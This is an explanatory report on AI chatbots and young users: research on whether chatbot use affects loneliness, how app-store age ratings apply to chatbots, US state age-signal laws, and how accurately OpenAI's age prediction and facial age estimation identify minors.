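People may also form an attachment to a chatbot that they started using for something else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of companion chatbots. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using them, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The gap is probably smaller among ChatGPT users, who did not choose a product built for companionship. Still, a survey limited to reasons for use will miss some of these relationships.

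None of these figures measures how many users are isolated. Crédoc, a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 in France used AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users had a more active social life than average, yet still felt lonely. A company looking for its isolated users would therefore need to find both people who see hardly anyone and people who feel lonely despite seeing others often, and it could easily miss both groups in its logs.

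### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people seek them out?

Loneliness and using chatbots for companionship seem to reinforce each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and those who did tended to become lonelier. Following the same people over time shows which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that leaves someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

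*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a smaller study of Chinese students, found effects in opposite directions. Students who felt supported by a chatbot at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But those who felt supported also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. A stricter model that separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people failed to produce a usable result, so the study can't show whether chatbot support changed these students or whether they differed from the start.

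Randomised trials can separate cause from effect, but only for the factors they randomise. The best-known trial of chatbot use, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 participants for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They compared participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

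None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial did not randomise how much participants used the chatbot, so this may be because lonely participants used it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

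### Two trials that changed how much people used AI

In early 2026, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) ran a much larger experiment in France that did include a group not asked to use a chatbot. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), and its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes a representative sample of the French population.

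The group that talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they rated the AI conversations enjoyable. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave a person less inclined to go out or call someone.

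This is the strongest evidence of harm so far because the sample was large and the results were consistent. But a trial of 12,000 people can detect very small effects, so there is better evidence that the effect is harmful than that it is large enough to matter in practice. Participants also knew which group they were in, and most would probably not have chosen to discuss their lives with an AI every day. Doing so at a researcher's request may affect people differently from doing so by choice.

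Zhao and colleagues instead had people stop using AI. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Of the participants, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not using it mainly for company.

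The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This small difference would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

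Participants' comments suggest a reason. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. About 42% of the comments described better social interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. If this explanation is right, a general-purpose chatbot can make someone slightly lonelier without any emotional conversation, because they ask it things they would otherwise have asked another person.

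People may not notice such an effect. In Pew's survey, few adults said chatbots affected their happiness or relationships, and the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt.

Companion chatbots may also displace human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less time with people, and that in turn to lower well-being. The study found no direct link between how intensely people used their chatbot and their later well-being.

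Zhao and colleagues' result warrants caution. They designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found, and small effects from such trials often shrink when others repeat them. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results. They also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

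The trial also gave mixed evidence on whether heavy use is the problem. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, but how many minutes a day they had used it made no difference.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The evidence that chatbots benefit users is strongest over minutes and days. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* describes a set of experiments in which people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot that researchers had instructed to be empathetic and friendly. This reduced their loneliness significantly, by about as much as talking to another person did. The improvement recurred when participants talked to the chatbot daily for a week. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness only a little, and one that the researchers made useless had no effect.

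The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that, in the same research, the companion did better than YouTube, video games or social media. The ordinary assistant's smaller effect is more relevant to general-purpose products, although these can also be warm and friendly.

Longer trials have found less benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester university students in Canada. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The AI friend worked no better than the journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

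*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial with 183 participants, compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with people who played word games. It also found no overall difference in loneliness or social health between the groups, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However, the trial probably had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

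These results can be reconciled. A pleasant conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood for an evening, even if a month of such conversations leaves them having dinner with other people less often. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since it may be better for someone than an evening of YouTube but worse than a call to a friend.

The balance could be different for people with nobody to call, and an average across the French population would not reveal it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older people in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was largest among people with few human connections. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The survey was done at a single point in time,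 so it can't show whether AI relieved anyone's loneliness.

Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. People often join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better anyway. A trial that offered a chatbot to some isolated older people at random, and followed everyone for months, could separate the chatbot's effect from improvement that would have happened without it.

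## What do app-store age ratings say about a chatbot?

An app-store age rating describes the sensitive content that a developer says its app may show. It does not establish who the app is for, so Claude can be rated Teen on Google Play even though Anthropic's terms exclude everyone under 18. Ratings also fit chatbots poorly because they depend on how often sensitive content appears, which varies from user to user with a chatbot. Several US states have passed laws requiring app stores or operating systems to give apps a user's age band. These laws could expose some false birth dates, but they do little about children who open a chatbot in a browser or on someone else's device.

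### How the stores produce a rating

Apple and Google both base age ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. On Apple's App Store, the developer states which kinds of sensitive content the app contains and, for most of them, whether it appears infrequently or frequently. According to Apple's *Age Ratings*, the company generates the rating from these answers. The app receives the highest age rating that any answer calls for.

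Apple's App Store now rates apps 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+. Apple added the top three ratings in July 2025 and dropped 12+ and 17+, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Apple re-rated existing apps using their developers' earlier answers, and added required questions about parental controls, age checks, medical topics and violence.

Developers must count a chatbot's output when they answer Apple's age-rating questions, none of which is specifically about chatbots. PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls* quotes Apple's instruction that "all app features, including AI assistants and chatbot functionality" affect how often sensitive content appears.

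Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* mentions conversational software in one category, "Dating and Relationships," which includes virtual companions that engage the user in sexual or romantic exchanges, whether scripted or generated. Any app with such a companion is rated 18+. A companion that offers only friendship does not fall into this category, even if users become attached to it. The medical category matters more for general-purpose chatbots. Infrequent medical or treatment information requires a 13+ rating, and frequent information requires 16+.

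On Google Play, the questionnaire comes from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which brings together rating authorities from different regions. Users in the US see labels such as Teen, which means suitable from about age 13. When the system launched, BetaNews' *Google revamps age rating system for Android apps in Play Store* reported that IARC's chairwoman, Patricia Vance, expected the questions to take only a few minutes. Software would assign the rating, and staff would check the most popular apps by hand.

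Both stores therefore start with what the developer reports about its app. Google can remove or suspend an app whose developer misrepresents its content, and it requires the developer to complete a new questionnaire when a change to the app affects the answers. A developer who disagrees with a rating can appeal directly to the IARC authority that issued it. In Australia, Apple asks a developer to resubmit an app if the regulator objects to its rating.

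Google also has a policy on AI-generated content, which explicitly covers text chatbots. It makes developers responsible for preventing their apps from generating prohibited material, such as content that exploits children. But the policy sets a minimum standard for users of every age, so it doesn't help a parent decide whether a permitted chatbot suits a 13-year-old.

### Ratings compared with minimum ages

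The table lists store ratings from 2026 alongside the minimum ages in the companies' terms. For Gemini and Meta AI, it gives the lowest tier that Apple's definitions allow for the content in their listings. The last row applies Apple's rule for romantic companions, for comparison.

| Chatbot | Store rating | Date | Minimum age in the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Apple: 13+ "with content restrictions" | 30 June 2026 | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 |
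| Gemini | Apple: at least 13+ | 23 November 2026 | 13 in many countries; younger through Family Link |
| Meta AI | Apple: at least 13+ | 26 May 2026 | 13 |
| Claude | Google Play: Teen | 13 June 2026 | 18 |
| Any companion with romantic or sexual exchanges | Apple: 18+ | 4 December 2026 | Varies by company |

The minimum age for Meta AI comes from Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, and the others from the companies' own terms and help pages.

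Claude has the widest gap between its store rating and its minimum age, at five years. Google's rules allow this because a rating covers an app's content and not other matters, such as consumer agreements. Google also warns users that a rating doesn't show whether the developer designed the app for a particular age group. Anthropic can therefore answer accurately about Claude's content, receive a Teen rating and still bar teenagers. A parent who sees "Teen" in the store could easily conclude that a 15-year-old may use Claude. The listing's additional label, "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised", doesn't mention the minimum age.

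Gemini's content warrants an age rating of at least 13, but younger children can use it through Family Link. Google emails the parent when the child first activates the app. The rating doesn't reflect the extra filters on these children's accounts.

A smaller discrepancy arises on phones running older versions of iOS. ChatGPT's app runs on iOS 17 and later, but Apple shows the new tiers only on iOS 26 and later. Under the old definitions, the answers in ChatGPT's listing would produce a rating of 12+, a year below OpenAI's minimum age. The old definitions may also explain why AppStance, an index of app listings, still showed Meta AI at 12+ in June 2026.

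### Why a chatbot's content is hard to rate

A chatbot developer can't list everything its product will say before release, the way a game studio can list every fight in its game, because a chatbot's content doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The developer can estimate how often a topic comes up across all users, but that average may describe few of them.

Apple's definitions give examples of each kind of content but no number that separates "infrequent" from "frequent". If 2% of a chatbot's conversations contained medical information, the developer could reasonably call it infrequent. But a 14-year-old with newly diagnosed diabetes who asks about insulin every day would find it in most of her conversations. The same difference between shares of activity and shares of users appears in the data on children's chatbot use.

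The listings suggest that companies interpret the questions differently. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI do much the same tasks, but OpenAI and Google both report infrequent medical information and infrequent sexual content, while Meta reports neither. Google and Meta report guns and mature themes, but OpenAI does not. Apple's examples of mature themes include war, real-world crime and moral dilemmas, which ChatGPT readily discusses.

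OpenAI's omission doesn't change ChatGPT's rating, because infrequent mature themes require only 9+. The reported frequency matters much more, since ChatGPT would move to 16+ if OpenAI reported either mature themes or medical information as frequent. Of the sensitive content in Meta AI's listing, only references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs require a rating above 9+.

An app's age tier depends on judgements that a parent can't see and that the definitions leave largely to the developer. These differences don't prove that any rating is wrong, because the products' safeguards differ and the companies updated their listings at different times.

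ChatGPT's rating also relies on OpenAI's ability to identify minors. According to Apple's label, some content may have a higher rating, but the developer manages access to it through controls in the app. The listed controls are age assurance and parental controls. Neither protects the 12-year-old who gave her birth year as 2004 unless age prediction identifies her as a minor. Otherwise, her parents would see a rating of 13+ in the store while she used the adult version.

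A rating can also become outdated when the model changes. A chatbot's model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. Google's rule about new questionnaires applies if the change affects the answers, but the developer has to notice that it does. Gemini's listing in November promoted two new models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon. Answers about an older model may not hold for its successors, even if the app looks the same.

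Checking a rating properly would require asking a chatbot the same sensitive questions many times, from accounts with different ages, and repeating the test after each major update. A single manual check, like those IARC promised for popular apps, would soon be out of date. In its review of Gemini for under-13s, Common Sense Media found that unsuitable material got past the filters, which shows why such tests are necessary.

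Apple's categories do not cover emotional dependence or how an app responds to a suicidal user. A chatbot could avoid violence, sex and swearing and still encourage a lonely teenager to rely on it instead of her friends. The questionnaire would not capture this unless the relationship became romantic or sexual.

### What an age signal adds

An app's age rating is the same for everyone who downloads it, whereas an age signal concerns the particular user. Apple announced in *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) that parents would be able to share a child's age range with apps without giving them the birth date. Apps request the range from the device through a software connection called the Declared Age Range API.

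The signal is only as accurate as the age recorded on the account. Some states require the store to verify that age. Elsewhere, it may just be the birth date someone entered when setting up the account. Anthropic, which is introducing its age restriction in stages across states, notes that another member of a family group may have set the age on an account.

California's law, which takes effect in 2027, relies on what parents declare. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), requires an operating system to ask for the age of a device's main user at account setup. The answer must come from an adult user or, for a child's device, a parent or guardian. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

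The developer must then treat the signal as the main evidence of the user's age. It may depart from the signal only if it has "clear and convincing" information of its own, such as an age that a parent supplied for a child's subaccount. A developer can't avoid its duties towards children by ignoring the signal, because it still counts as knowing the user's age.

This could make a large difference for the girl who claimed to be 22. Suppose her parents give her a new phone in January 2027, when she is still 12, and enter her true birth date. When she installs ChatGPT, OpenAI will receive a signal that she is under 13. The birth year she once typed into ChatGPT is unlikely to count as clear and convincing evidence against that signal. OpenAI could not have learned that she is under 13 from age prediction alone.

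If she sets up the phone herself and enters 2004 again, the signal will carry the false date to every app that requests it. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for an erroneous signal. The law also forbids the companies it covers from prompting users to change their age information, so an app may not coach a child to claim to be older.

Shared devices pose a similar problem. The signal describes the main user, so a 10-year-old who borrows her mother's tablet appears to be an adult. California's law creates no liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device.

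Under the law, if a child uses a chatbot's app, the developer's knowledge of her age also applies when she uses the same account on its website. But the developer receives no age signal for a child who has only used the website. In April 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) proposed that browsers pass the signal to websites with a legal duty to verify age. The legislature later dropped this proposal. It also exempted operating systems from providing the signal if their licences let anyone copy, modify and redistribute them.

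The gap could be large for chatbots. Many children probably use Gemini in a browser or on a school computer, as the Aura data suggested, and a check at download would miss them.

### Four states, two kinds of law

Texas, Utah and Louisiana require app stores to establish users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. California requires neither proof of age nor consent.

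| State | What the law requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Stores verify age and obtain parental consent | Enforceable since 28 May 2026, while a constitutional challenge continues |
| Utah | Stores verify age and obtain parental consent | Postponed from 6 May 2026 to 2027 |
| Louisiana | Stores verify age and obtain parental consent | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| California | Operating systems ask for age and provide a signal | Starts on 1 January 2027; devices set up earlier have until 1 July 2027 |

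The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued that the Texas law violated the constitutional right to free speech. On 23 December 2025, Judge Pitman agreed that it probably did and blocked the whole law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act Enjoined* quotes his order, which compares the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor can enter or buy a book.

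A federal appeals court paused that order on 28 May 2026, according to CCIA's *Appeals Court Pauses Injunction on Texas' App Store Law* (2026). On 6 July, the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The law can apply while the lawsuits continue in lower courts, according to Totenberg and Martin's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). The Court's decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

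Utah avoided a similar ruling by leaving enforcement of its law entirely to private lawsuits. CCIA had already sued the state's attorney general in February 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Update on Utah App Store Law*. Mondaq's *Key Developments with State App Store Accountability Acts* reports that the challengers dropped their case because there was no longer a state enforcer to sue. Deseret News (2026) reported that legislators postponed the law to see how technology companies would respond.

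Louisiana repealed its 2025 law and passed a new one, though some accounts describe the law as merely delayed. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 185 (HB 977)* (2026), a minor's account must be connected to a parent's, and the parent must consent before the child downloads an app, makes an in-app purchase or opens a preinstalled app. The last requirement matters for assistants that phone makers preinstall, because a rule limited to downloads would not cover them.

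Louisiana law also gives age ratings some legal weight. A developer meets its duty to set an app's age category if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. The law could therefore protect a chatbot company that answered a standard questionnaire honestly, even if the questionnaire measured the wrong things. If the company's own evidence of a user's age conflicts with the app store's age signal, the company may generally follow the signal. But if it actually knows that its own evidence is more accurate, it must use that evidence or the lower of the two ages.

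More states may follow soon. Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* listed a similar Alabama law due to start on 1 January 2027.

### Should the store check ages?

The main argument for checking age at the store or on the device is that a family has to do it only once. If every app verified age separately, a teenager might have to send identity documents to dozens of companies, and many teenagers don't have suitable documents. With a signal from the store or device, each app needs only an age band. California's committee presented this as a compromise between typed birth dates, which are easy to fake, and methods that require documents, facial images or extensive behavioural data.

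A request for parental consent would also alert some parents who don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot. It would help enforce OpenAI's requirement that teenagers have a parent's permission, which is now only stated in its terms.

But a parent's consent applies to the whole app. Common Sense Media points out that teenagers with Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook already have Meta AI, which appears alongside their friends in direct messages. A parent who approves Instagram so that a child can talk to classmates has also approved a chatbot, perhaps without realising it.

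Opponents object most strongly to the effects on privacy and speech. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, dropped its opposition to California's 2026 amendments after legislators removed the website provisions and exempted open-source operating systems. It still considers the underlying 2025 law a threat to anonymity, privacy and security. The concern is greater in Texas, where stores must verify ages, including those of adults. Texas also requires parental consent for most apps, so a 17-year-old needs a parent's approval for a dictionary as well as for a chatbot.

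Companies also disagree about who should bear the cost and the blame. Biometric Update's *Louisiana sees age assurance legislation battle* describes a dispute between social media companies and app stores over an earlier Louisiana bill, which originally placed the duty on stores alone. CCIA objected that every method involves trade-offs between privacy, accuracy and cost. Both sides have a commercial interest in assigning the work to someone else, but these trade-offs remain whoever does it.

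The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, suggested another use for the store's information. Under its proposal, developers could tell stores to block all downloads by minors and so avoid the rest of California's requirements. The committee objected that any company could then exclude minors just to avoid complying, and that families would no longer get to decide. Claude's terms already exclude minors, so a block would enforce them before the download. But developers whose chatbots are open to teenagers would lose the reason to build a safer version.

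An age signal from the device seems worth having for chatbots, provided companies don't treat it as proof. It requires little from families and can correct a false birth date that a chatbot would otherwise accept. Verification should catch more false ages, but it requires much more personal data and leaves the same gaps on the web and on shared devices. Once California's system starts, researchers could compare how many known minors are identified to chatbots as adults there and in Texas, which would show how much verification adds.

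## How well do age checks find minors?

ChatGPT's age checks miss many of the minors who say they are adults. OpenAI's age prediction reportedly treated about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of the 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week. In a test published in October 2026, the system left several accounts in the adult version even after testers wrote that they were 13. Selfies and identity documents can catch more minors, but they require more personal data, and OpenAI mostly uses them to let adults leave the teen version.

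### Declared birth dates

Asking for a birth date is the least intrusive check because it records only what people say about their age. For Common Sense Media's risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19. They were asked for an age each time but never for proof.

Almost all errors in self-declared ages make the user seem older, since children have a reason to overstate their age and adults have little reason to understate theirs.

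A false birth date can also cause a child to be misclassified years later. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to meet OpenAI's minimum age, her account will give her age as 18 when she is 15. If OpenAI relies on that date, she will get the adult version three years early.

It is unclear how often other checks correct a false date of birth. On the day the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not disclosed how well it detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age.

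### OpenAI's age prediction, step by step

OpenAI's check on false birth dates, age prediction, draws on data that the company already holds, so users don't have to provide anything new. But it has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well as children. OpenAI's help page and its January announcement describe a process with five steps:

1. A model combines signals from the account and its use, such as conversation topics and times of day, with the age the user stated.
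2. If the user seems to be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to the teen version. OpenAI says it also defaults to a safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.
3. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify her age, but can normally keep using the teen version without doing so.
4. An adult can appeal through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country.
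5. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

The age prediction can change over time, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may still be moved out of it. A successful check with Persona ends the predictions, so if Persona mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, age prediction will not correct the error later.

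OpenAI's model uses stated age as one of its signals, so a child who enters an adult's birth date gives it false evidence. OpenAI does not say how much weight the model gives that date.

Minors missed by the earlier step have no reason to go to Persona for the stronger checks, so a more accurate selfie check would do little to find them.

### Estimating the errors

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect, but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal covered OpenAI's plan to allow erotic chats for adults, which the company had just postponed indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system had "at times" classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid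 safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage but omits "at times". Those words suggest that the rate varied and may since have changed.

Taken at face value, the two figures give:

missed minors = 100 million × 12% = 12 million

This estimate could be too high. Teenagers who state their real age go straight to the teen version, so age prediction matters mainly for those who don't. If half of the 100 million gave their real age and the system missed 12% of the rest, 6 million would be in the adult version.

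But the 12% error rate could also be too low for minors who lie about their age. OpenAI could measure the error only on accounts whose owners' real ages it knew, and children who conceal their age are probably underrepresented among them. These children may also be harder to detect, because their stated age suggests they are adults.

The number of adults whom the system misfiles depends on a second error rate, which is unknown. The following calculation therefore assumes one. Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January 2026. Subtracting 100 million minors leaves 700 million adults. If the system mistook 5% of them for minors, the results would be:

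misfiled adults = 700 million × 5% = 35 million

correctly identified minors = 100 million − 12 million = 88 million

share of accounts classed as minors that really are = 88 ÷ (88 + 35) ≈ 72%

More than a quarter of the accounts in the teen version would then belong to adults, even though the system was right about 95% of adults. This happens because adults outnumber minors by seven to one, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. The share is sensitive to the assumption:

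| Assumed error rate for adults | Misfiled adults | Share of accounts classed as minors that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 93% |
| 5% | 35 million | 72% |
| 10% | 70 million | 56% |

If OpenAI moves accounts to the teen version on weaker evidence, it will identify more minors but also misclassify more adults.

With a 5% error rate, the adult version would have 665 million adults and 12 million minors misclassified as adults, or about one minor in every 56 users. Checking users' documents at random would therefore inconvenience about 55 adults for each minor found.

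ChatGPT has grown since January, and Common Sense Media cites more than 1 billion weekly users as of September 2026. If the proportions have stayed the same, the head counts above are now at least a quarter higher.

### A week as a 13-year-old on an adult account

Common Sense Media tested age prediction by opening several accounts with a stated age of 19 and using them as young adolescents might. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places.

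In the tests described in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers then stated that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT's replies reflected this, and one said, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But the accounts stayed in the adult version, and ChatGPT did not ask anyone to verify their age.

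The model that answers questions evidently had information that was not used in the age classification. Some caution is reasonable because people also write "I'm 13" in jokes, stories and questions on behalf of a child. But repeated statements of age, together with a week of homework and school gossip, should at least prompt a request to verify the user's age.

The mismatch could also mislead parents. A mother who sees ChatGPT refer to her son's age could reasonably assume that the teen protections are on.

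The result seems hard to reconcile with a 12% error rate. If the system caught 88% of such accounts within a week and its errors were independent, the chance of it missing three out of three would be about 0.2%. The system may need more time, since OpenAI's signals include patterns of use and account age, and a week-old account offers little of either. Alternatively, the 12% figure may be based on minors who are easier to recognise than those who registered as adults.

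The test cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because it covered only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and adults were imitating children. Real 13-year-olds may write differently, make different mistakes or use ChatGPT at more revealing times. The test does show that a child can spend a week in the adult version while giving strong signs of her age. Fowler, who is part of the same organisation, argues that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before giving them access.

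A November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account and found weaknesses in age assurance and delays in enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI has since introduced age prediction more widely, so the evaluation is weak evidence about the present system.

### Adults who ended up in the teen version

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult customers who were placed in the teen version as age prediction rolled out worldwide. The article suggests that a new account, late-night use or questions on topics that interest teenagers might have contributed. It gives no count, and annoyed users are more likely to post online than satisfied ones, so these complaints cannot be used to estimate the share of adults affected.

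Many of these adults objected more to having to prove their age than to being mistaken for minors. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others suspected that the company was preparing to demand ID from everyone, or feared that it would use their photos to train its models.

OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the document, and that Persona deletes them within seven days of verification. TechRadar reported that Persona passes back only a yes-or-no result, but OpenAI's current help page says the company also receives a date of birth or an age prediction.

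An adult can also object to age prediction itself. OpenAI accepts objections by email and, where verification is available, stops predicting a user's age once Persona, an outside company, has confirmed it. An adult who doesn't want their conversations analysed for signs of youth may therefore have to give Persona a photograph.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation measures how old a person looks. The user takes a live image, and a model trained on faces of known ages estimates the person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The software returns either the estimate or only whether the person appears to be above a threshold age. It does not need to identify the person.

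Australia tested age assurance technology before its minimum age for social media took effect. According to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. They included age inference, which draws on existing information about a user. OpenAI's age prediction belongs to this category. The government concluded that age assurance was practical, though no single method suited every case.

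The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports more mixed results for facial estimation, based on about 28,000 facial image tests of schoolchildren and test shoppers. The table shows the share of people of each age who passed a check for being at least 13, averaged across seven vendors, and the share who passed a check for being at least 16, averaged across six.

| True age | Passed the 13+ check | Passed the 16+ check |
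|---|---|---|
| 11 | 47% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed the check for 16, while about one in seven 16-year-olds failed it. The organisers excluded two vendors whose systems performed poorly at this threshold, and including them would have made the results worse.

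The trial's written conclusions are more favorable than its data. They describe the 13+ check as reliably rejecting 11- and 12-year-olds, but about half of the 11-year-olds and most of the 12-year-olds passed. The text also gives rejection rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, while the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%. The table is more trustworthy because it includes sample sizes and matching pass and fail rates.

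The organisers reasonably reply to the high error rates that it is a misunderstanding to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age, because nobody can tell from a face whether someone is 17 years and 11 months old or has just turned 18. They recommend a buffer on either side of the threshold. A service for adults might admit people who look at least 21, refuse those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for other evidence.

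Some systems were also less accurate for older adults, non-white people, and women and girls close to the age threshold. The systems' training data included few Indigenous Australians. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial* notes that academics objected to the overall verdict.

Persona was among the vendors offering facial estimation in the trial. The averages cover several companies' systems, so they don't show how often Persona's would mistake a minor for an adult.

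### Raising the pass mark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested many more algorithms on a much larger collection of faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) used about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. They have updated the results as developers submitted new software.

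One measure, Challenge 25, is named after a rule that some shops follow when selling alcohol. Anyone who appears to be at least 25 passes, and everyone else must prove their age in another way. In the August 2025 update, the share of minors who passed depended heavily on their age and the algorithm. The figures below give equal weight to both sexes and to people born in six regions of the world.

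| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Regula 000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Dermalog 002 | 4.6% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

The best algorithms would stop nearly all 14-year-olds, while the worst would let a quarter of them through. It is therefore hard to judge how well a company's facial age estimation protects children without knowing which algorithm it uses and what estimated age it requires. OpenAI's help page gives neither for Persona's selfie check.

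A higher pass mark catches more minors, but it also sends more adults to a second check. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated both effects. For an earlier algorithm from Idemia, a French company, they found:

| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | Below 0.1% | 25.0% |

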